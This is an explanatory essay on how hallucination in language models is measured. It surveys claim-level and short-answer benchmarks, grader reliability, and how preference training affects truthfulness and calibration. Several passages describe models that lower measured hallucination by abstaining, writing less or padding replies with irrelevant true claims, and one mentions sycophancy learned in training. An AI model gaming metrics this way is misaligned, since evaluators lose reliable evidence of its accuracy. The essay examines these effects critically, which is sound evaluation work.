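A model's hallucination rate can fall because the model has learned more facts, but also because it answers "I don't know" more often or writes less. A single percentage rarely shows which of these happened. A model that makes no claims gets a perfect score, just as one that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. To interpret a reduction, a reader needs to know what the researchers counted, what they checked it against and which cases they left out.

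### Attribution to a source

The most direct method is to ask people whether a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) sets out rules for this, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system supplies a passage $P$ along with its statement $s$, and the statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept "According to $P$, $s$". The AIS score is the share of statements that pass. This test is stricter than LaMDA's groundedness score, which accepted support from anywhere.

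Statements in a conversation often depend on what came before. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". A rater has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" before checking it. Raters therefore first decide whether they can interpret the reply, then whether the source supports it.

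Raters also have to decide how much inference to allow. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date and an album's release date supports an answer about his age at the release only if the rater subtracts one date from the other. Another passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the system's answer gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

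AIS deliberately leaves truth out, and Rashkin and colleagues recommend judging the quality of sources separately.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A long reply usually mixes true and false claims, so a single yes-or-no judgement loses a lot of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore*, which splits a reply into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. They tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source.

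Suppose a model writes this biography: "Mary I was Queen of England and Ireland. The daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon, she was born in 1520 and came to the throne in 1553. Her reign was fascinating." A grader splits the biography into claims, looks up passages about Mary, and labels each claim.

| Claim | Does Wikipedia support it? |
|---|---|
| Mary I was Queen of England | Yes |
| Mary I was Queen of Ireland | Yes |
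| She was the daughter of Henry VIII | Yes |
| She was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon | Yes |
| She was born in 1520 | No, she was born in 1516 |
| She came to the throne in 1553 | Yes |
| Her reign was fascinating | No, this is an opinion |

Five of the seven claims have support, so the biography scores 71%. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, is 29%. In general, a reply with $n$ claims scores

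$$f=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n},$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the chosen source supports claim number $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers. Prompts on which it abstains drop out.

A model's factual accuracy score depends on how irrelevant facts and abstentions are counted. For ChatGPT in 2023, human raters found 50.0% of the content supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the model abstained on the remaining 14.2%. Its published score of 58.3% leaves out abstentions but counts irrelevant facts against the model (50.0 divided by 85.8). Leaving out irrelevant facts as well would have raised the score to about 65%. The score depends even more on which people the model is asked about, since ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

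SAFE (2024) extended claim checking to other subjects. Researchers often use it with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-generated prompts on 38 topics. SAFE splits a reply into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search. The rewriting is necessary because nobody can check "His notable film credits include *The Game*" without knowing who he is.

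Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued in *VERISCORE* that both methods still check things that no source could settle, such as opinions and advice. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims about an event or state that a reliable source could confirm. It would drop the sentence about Mary's fascinating reign, leaving five supported claims out of six. The hallucination rate would fall from 29% to 17%, although the biography hasn't changed.

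### Adding a measure of completeness

FActScore measures only precision, the share of claims that have support. SAFE and VeriScore combine it with recall, which measures whether the reply contains enough. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ the total number and $K$ the number expected of a complete reply, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

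$F_1@K$ is zero if the reply has no supported claims. With $K=20$, the Mary biography has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.25 and an $F_1@K$ of 0.38. A reply containing only "Mary I was Queen of England" has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.05 and its $F_1@K$ is about 0.10.

Nobody knows how many facts a biography should contain, so $K$ is a convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per reply across all the tested models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it as the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same biographies from an untrained model with several values of $K$, and the score was 0.44 with $K=5$ and 0.33 with $K=29$. Adding a model that makes many claims to a comparison can therefore raise $K$ and lower every other model's score.

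Recall also treats all facts as equal. Min and colleagues give the example of a longer biography of Mary that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A count of supported claims would miss that omission.

### Saying less and saying more

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) shows why the number of correct claims matters. Training reduced the average number of claims in a model's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, and the hallucination rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model had become more selective or just terse. The counts show that it had become more selective, since correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6 per biography, while incorrect ones fell from about 21 to 5. In another setting, with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the same reward produced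 very short replies that lowered the hallucination rate but gave the user little information.

Two older models show the opposite problem, where the rate is the same but the amount of content differs greatly. Min and colleagues estimated that Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna wrote 46. That is roughly 7 correct and 10 unsupported facts for Alpaca, against 18 correct and 27 unsupported for Vicuna. Which model is better depends on whether the reader can check the facts.

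Abstention can distort the result even more. In a test by Amatya and colleagues, KnowRL, a training method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, appeared to improve a model's accuracy on short factual questions from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the metric excluded refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the 500 questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by adding irrelevant true statements. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model in the same study wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil, which are easy claims to support. Among models that wrote long replies, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of prompts when Amatya and colleagues excluded irrelevant claims.

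Evaluators need a separate rule for scoring replies that contain no claims. One model in the study usually answered in a single word, so most of its replies contained nothing to check. Its precision on the broader prompts was 10% when these replies counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

### Short questions with known answers

Questions with one short answer are much easier to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, including who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One person wrote each question, another answered it independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. The writers also kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI model responses got wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are far higher than they would be on everyday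 questions.

A language model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an F-score that combines the two:

$$F=\frac{2c}{N+m}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $m$ the number of attempts and $N$ the number of questions. This is the harmonic mean of $c/N$ and $c/m$.

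The F-score can reward guessing. One more attempt with a probability $q$ of being right adds $q$ to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the number of attempts, which raises the score whenever $q$ is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore benefits from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

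*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Besides correct, incorrect and not attempted, the grader can mark an answer partially correct if it is accurate but not precise enough. For example, "25" is partially correct when the right answer is 24.8.

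With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the main score is the Omniscience Index:

$$\mathrm{OI}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A model that answers nothing gets 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The benchmark also reports

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. This is very different from the share of answers that are wrong.

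### How the denominator reverses a ranking

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 2. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors out of all questions | 8% | 20% |
| Errors out of attempted questions | 8.2% | 33% |
| Errors out of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 33% |
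| SimpleQA F-score | 91% | 50% |
| Omniscience Index | 82 | 20 |

Model A gives more than twice as many correct answers as the other model and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Yet its hallucination rate is much higher by AA-Omniscience's definition, because it guessed instead of abstaining on 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right.

This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose an earlier version of model A had 80 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 12 abstentions, for a rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%. If it then learns ten of the answers on which it used to abstain, it still has 8 wrong answers but only 2 abstentions, so its rate doubles to 8 out of 10, or 80%.

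The measure is still useful for some purposes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that recognises when it lacks an answer can pass the question to a search tool. But a low hallucination rate doesn't mean that most answers are right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

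The ranking of two models can depend on whether errors are counted over all questions or only attempted ones. In Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36.1% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 48.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 55.5% wrong and o1-preview 53.0%. Claude made fewer errors overall only because it abstained more often.

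### Faithfulness to a supplied document

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model sticks to the contents of a document the user supplies, such as a contract or a medical study. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as for a summary or an explanation. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as accurate only if the document or the user's request supports every claim that needs support.

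A vague reply would pass this test easily. Asked why a company's revenue fell, a model could answer that the company "faced challenges". The benchmark therefore also checks whether the reply does what the user asked and counts it as inaccurate if it doesn't. With three language models as judges, the final score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} e_r\,g_{j,r},$$

where $N$ is the number of replies, $e_r$ is 1 if reply $r$ answers the request, and $g_{j,r}$ is 1 if judge $j$ finds it fully grounded. Both are 0 otherwise.

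Like AIS, the benchmark measures faithfulness and not truth.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Chen and colleagues report that their training reduced hallucination in long replies by 39.3%. The average rate on two tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is 24.4 percentage points. The relative figure is the drop divided by the starting rate:

$$\frac{61.9-37.5}{61.9}\approx 39\%.$$

Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only "39%" could easily think that 39 of every 100 claims went from false to true. More than a third of claims were still wrong after training.

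The difference between relative and absolute reductions matters most when rates are low. In OpenAI's published results for five models with web browsing, hallucination rates on LongFact and FActScore prompts ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. Going from 1% to 0.5% is a 50% relative reduction, but it removes only one unsupported claim per 200 claims. That is hard to notice for one person reading one reply, though it may still matter a lot in a service with many millions of users.

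### How well automatic graders agree with people

Checking a model's output by hand is slow and expensive (Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023), so nearly all large comparisons now use language models as graders. The graders' reliability depends mainly on whether they have an answer key.

Language-model graders that are given an answer key are about as reliable as people. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with the grader on two. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which two people independently graded 400 short answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two language models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160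 replies, which suggests that the grading is consistent, but both models could still make the same mistake.

Claims from long replies are harder to judge, and people often disagree about them. Even the first step, splitting the reply into claims, is difficult. Three raters in Song and colleagues' 2024 study compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, and chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. They objected to claims such as "3.2 is a number" and to four overlapping claims about one museum.

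For the second step, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 biography claims. The grader, GPT-5 nano, agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested 958 claims and found 69% agreement between VeriScore and human annotators, and 72% between the annotators. The kappas were only 0.27 and 0.30. The annotators also relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results, which could have inflated its agreement with them.

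Model graders did better on AI search answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three language models with two human annotators on about 100 claims each, and agreement ranged from 80.4% to 95.0%. Part of that range came from differences between the annotators. All three models had lower agreement with the first annotator, who accepted some borderline claims that GPT-5.2 marked as overstated.

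When people disagree with each other on a quarter of claims, a grader that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other meets only a modest standard. People may not be the better judges, either. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a fact-checking agent matched the reference labels on pairs of long factual replies more often than human annotators did. A grader's results can also depend heavily on its setup. In the same study, changing GPT-4o's prompt and the way its answer was read moved its agreement with those labels from 63% to 78%.

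### Errors in one direction

Random grading errors partly cancel out over many claims, but errors that mostly go in one direction can make models look much better or worse than they are.

Amatya and colleagues found such a bias in VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Suppose VeriScore accepts 40 of 100 claims and rejects 60. If those percentages held, about 60 of the 100 claims would actually be supported, so the true hallucination rate would be around 40% instead of 60%.

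The judges in FACTS Grounding had the opposite bias. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on about 400 labelled replies and chose the best of seven prompts for each judge. Even with those prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. Their overall accuracy was 81% to 87%, but a judge that passed every reply would have done about as well, because some 87% of the replies were grounded.

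A lenient judge also makes improvements look smaller than they are. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% of ungrounded replies and wrongly failed 11% of grounded ones. With these error rates, if a model's true share of ungrounded replies fell from 20% to 10%, the measured share would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

The bias can also differ between the models being tested. One of Min and colleagues' automatic graders came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 points for ChatGPT, but scored the search-based PerplexityAI 9.9 points too low. Using an automatic grader to compare a model before and after it gains access to search is therefore riskier than using one to compare two versions of the same system.

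### Missing evidence, ambiguous claims and old answer keys

Many of the claims that claim-checkers count as hallucinations are neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence found. In Song and colleagues' study, people checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and only 9 contradicted. VeriScore labels both the inconclusive and the contradicted claims "unsupported". This is reasonable if the aim is to reward claims that a user can verify, but the number of unsupported claims is a poor estimate of how many are false.

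Changing the evidence used to check claims can also change which model scores highest. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long replies, and two trained models moved from below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The other claims weren't necessarily false, since Wikipedia leaves out many true details about a person.

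Some claims are too ambiguous to check. One claim in Song and colleagues' data was that a systematic review on sex differences and nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, but no search could settle it because the claim didn't identify the review. Splitting replies into claims is also inconsistent. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, two runs on the same replies produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

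Answer keys also contain mistakes, so even a perfectly accurate model would appear to make a few errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions had two right answers. For others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, reputable sources disagreed.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) addressed these faults in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original. They removed duplicates, including most of 119 questions about the founding of Colombian towns, and corrected or dropped questions with conflicting sources. They allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. The old grader marked an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers wrong when the key gave 8,282, and the new one accepts it. Rewriting the numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5%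 to 58.4% without any change to the model.

Some answer keys and sources become outdated. SimpleQA's writers avoided questions whose answers were likely to change, but a checker that uses a 2023 copy of Wikipedia can't confirm a true claim about 2025. Benchmarks also change. Amatya and colleagues found that the same model's scores shifted by about 19 points on a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the FACTS Grounding prompts but replaced the judges, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

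### What a reported reduction should state

At a minimum, a report should give the hallucination rate before and after training, define its numerator and denominator, and give the number of correct, incorrect and missing answers. For long replies, it should also give the average number of supported and unsupported claims and explain how it treats irrelevant claims and replies with no claims. The evaluation should use the same prompts, evidence and grader for both versions of the model. The report should name the grader, give the date of the evidence, state how often people agreed with the grader's acceptances and rejections, and include a margin of error.

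In Chen and colleagues' biographies, correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6 per biography and incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against ten retrieved passages.

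## Does general preference training make models more truthful?

Training on people's choices between replies has made some models more truthful and others less so. People make these choices for many reasons besides accuracy. In one case, training improved one measure of truthfulness and worsened another. It has worked best against popular misconceptions. It can also make a model overconfident, which makes its remaining falsehoods harder to detect.

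### InstructGPT's mixed results

The best-known evidence that general preference training makes models more truthful comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models of early 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tested them on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, in which a reply should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT was trained with SFT and then RLHF, and this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

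OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced the models, does separate them. Its figures combine models of three sizes.

| Model | Replies with made-up information (%) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 41.4 | 0.224 |
| SFT only | 7.8 | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT (SFT, then RLHF) | 17.2 | 0.413 |

SFT produced all of the reduction in made-up information, and RLHF then reversed part of it. The post's figure for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the SFT rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, SFT changed the score little and RLHF doubled it. InstructGPT is therefore only partial evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination.

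The SFT model may have invented less partly because it wrote less. Ouyang and colleagues suspected it of giving "very short or degenerate responses" in a separate test of toxic language, and a very short summary contains few details that could be invented.

The change on TruthfulQA is clearer in the paper's results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Automated graders judged whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

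| Model | True (%) | True and informative (%) | True, with instruction (%) | True and informative, with instruction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| RLHF | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| RLHF with pre-training text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

Without the instruction, SFT raised the share of true answers by 23 percentage points but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 2. It had mostly taught the model to give true but uninformative answers. RLHF raised the share of true and informative answers from 27% to 75%.

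Misconceptions are a favourable case for preference training, though, because a large corpus usually contains both a myth and its rebuttal, and raters' choices can make the model more likely to give the rebuttal. Those choices can't supply a birthday that isn't in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues similarly accept that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but argue that other hallucinations persist and may even get worse.

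InstructGPT also kept some faults that better training data might have removed. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that some experts believe this helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this error to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model's answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspect this hedging arose because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

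### A worse record in smaller models

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models at each stage of training and got a much less encouraging result. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, plus Llama-7B. The training data was about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then trained it further with PPO and, separately, with DPO.

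| Test | Average change from the untuned model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true answer to TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Agreeing with stereotyped statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
| Revealing information the user asked to keep private | Leaks up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Recognising that a wrong act is wrong | 31% better | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
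| Producing toxic text | No clear change | None |

These are relative changes. In the ethics test, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of wrong acts before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The average drop is 17.5 percentage points, or 31% of the starting rate. The 25% fall in truthfulness is presumably also relative, for example a drop from 32% to 24%.

The ethics gain may also be smaller than it seems. All 983 acts in that test were wrong, so a model that always answered "yes, this is immoral" would get a perfect score. The same habit of saying yes would worsen the stereotype result, because always answering "yes, I agree" in that test would get the worst possible score. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in stereotyping to a similar cause, sycophancy learned from the helpfulness data.

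Li and colleagues' truthfulness result is the opposite of OpenAI's. In OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the share of true answers from 22% to 44%, and RLHF raised it further to 59%. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' largest models were of similar size. But OpenAI's models wrote their own answers, while Li's picked from four or five options.

The training data also differed, and if most of the damage occurred during the SFT stage, I would give that difference more weight than the test format.

 

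OpenAI's SFT data consisted of replies that people had written as good examples. In Anthropic's collection, a language model wrote the replies, and the preferred one only had to be better than the alternative. SFT on the preferred replies teaches the model to copy their faults too. For example, 5.7% of them were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected replies, so SFT teaches some toxicity, which only the later comparison stage reduces. The model could learn false statements from preferred replies in the same way, although Li and colleagues did not count such statements.

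### Confidence after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included charts of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues note when reprinting the charts, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

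The two training objectives explain much of the difference. Suppose that answer A is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind and answer B on the other 40%. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Any other level of confidence costs the model something.

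A reward has no such balancing point. Suppose a reward model scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best strategy is to answer A every time. With the usual penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimal model gives odds of

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} \approx 11,$$

or a probability of about 92% for A. The model now looks 92% sure of an answer that is right 60% of the time. It hasn't learned anything new about the question, and its most likely answer is the same as before.

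### When ten samples agree

The same sharpening makes repeated answers more alike. In the example above, the chance that ten independent samples all give the same answer rises from 0.6% before training to about 42% after.

This matters because a popular way to detect hallucination is to ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. The software groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy

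$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Ten answers split five, three and two have an entropy of about 1.03, which suggests that the model is unsure. Ten answers in one group have an entropy of zero, whether they are all right or all wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model gives only equivalent answers when it answers the same question repeatedly. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 1.0% of TruthfulQA questions, and the aligned version did so on 28.5%. In a larger test with 790 questions, all the answers after alignment fell into a single group for 40% of questions when the software grouped them by shared word pairs, and for 79% when it compared numerical representations of their meaning. More random sampling barely helped, as 38% of questions still produced a single group at a temperature of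 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common.

On the questions with a single group, entropy predicted whether answers were right no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens was still weakly predictive, with an AUC of 0.603. Two replies can express the same claim even if the model was uncertain about several words in each.

Liu blames DPO for the loss of variety. In one series of models built on Mistral-7B, the share of questions with a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But Tulu 3, another series whose training included DPO, ended at only 0.5%. Training details seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm. The large jump for Qwen is hard to attribute to preference training alone, because the comparison covers everything its developers did after pre-training.

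Agreement between samples is weaker evidence of knowledge in an aligned model than in a base model. Consistent answers aren't a fault in themselves, since a model that knows the capital of France should name it every time. But a company that tuned a hallucination detector on one type of model should test it again on the other.

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

SFT can teach a model to assert things it has no basis for. For example, one of OpenAI's workers answered a question about the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress by explaining that muscular tension keeps the glottis open to maximise airflow. Imitating this reply teaches a model to use what it learned in pre-training if that included the explanation, and otherwise to make up a confident anatomical explanation.

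The training loss is computed the same way whether or not the model already knows the facts in a reply, and the person writing the reply can't tell whether it does. Adding examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model can answer, the model learns to withhold knowledge. The right example depends on what the model has learned, so an example that suits one model can be wrong for another.

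According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and raise them later. A plausible explanation is that early training mainly teaches the model to answer in the right form, using facts it already has. After that, the remaining loss comes mostly from facts it lacks, and further training pushes it to state those too. Lin, Gao and colleagues likewise found that training on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination.

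This pattern makes training length important. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes through the data, although the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first. They continued because reward scores and human ratings kept rising. Nobody has shown that the extra passes made InstructGPT's SFT model hallucinate more, but a developer who uses preference scores to decide when to stop could easily miss such an increase.

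Reinforcement learning could in principle correct the problem, because it scores answers the model generates itself. The scores help only if the reward model can distinguish a known fact from an invented one. If a person's birthday wasn't in its training data, the reward model can't identify the right date and may overrate any confident answer. One remedy is to make reward models conservative, so that they give low scores to claims they can't evaluate.

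### Why guessing pays

Even a model that knows exactly how unsure it is may do better by guessing. Suppose a test uses the kind of scoring that Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score from giving it is

$$q - c(1-q).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

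$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty for errors ($c=0$), the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With $c=1$, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $c=3$, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues express the same rule by choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. They list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.

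Consider a hypothetical test of 100 questions. The model has a 96% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30 and 10% on the last 20. If it follows the rule, the expected results are:

| Penalty for an error | Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | All 100 | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| 1 | The 96% and 60% groups | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | The 96% group | 48 | 2 | 50 |

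A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the first strategy highest, even though it produces 16 times as many errors as the last. Moving from no penalty to a penalty of 1 loses just two right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones, but the next step loses 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The exception, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some hallucination. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favour models that guess. The researchers argue that adding a few more hallucination tests would not change this much because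 the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

They propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating it in the question, as some school exams do. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer. A model tuned for a 50% threshold will lose to a more cautious one if the test has a hidden threshold of 90%, and beat it if the hidden threshold is 10%. If each question states its threshold, one model can adjust to all of them.

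This argument explains an incentive to guess, and the survey of benchmarks supports it, but neither shows how much hallucination the scoring has caused. Preference training also doesn't use benchmark scores as its reward. A rater who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one may give both the same credit, which encourages guessing even more than $c=0$ does. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility discouraged guessing, but seems to have produced needless hedging about pumpkins.

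The rule also depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 90% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time will answer them, because 90% is above the threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Changing the scoring will therefore work poorly if training has damaged calibration, unless the new scoring also improves it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

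Language models inevitably produce some false text, but only in a trivial sense. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability, as most do, will occasionally produce a false one, though that probability could be tiny. The serious version of the claim rests on statistical lower bounds, which apply to models that closely imitate their training text.

The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the bound to questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

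$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the model's error rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ again measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and an $\mathrm{sr}$ of 20%, a model with $\delta=0$ must be wrong at least 18% of the time. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the bound no longer requires any errors.

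A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining more often than people do in its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

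"Calibration" in this theorem means a close match with the training text, which is narrower than the usual sense of confidence matching accuracy. A model that always abstains when unsure has a large $\delta$, but its confidence can still match its accuracy. Developers have good reason to give up the close match with the training text. GPT-4's poorer match between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a different kind of loss, and it doesn't lead to any abstention.

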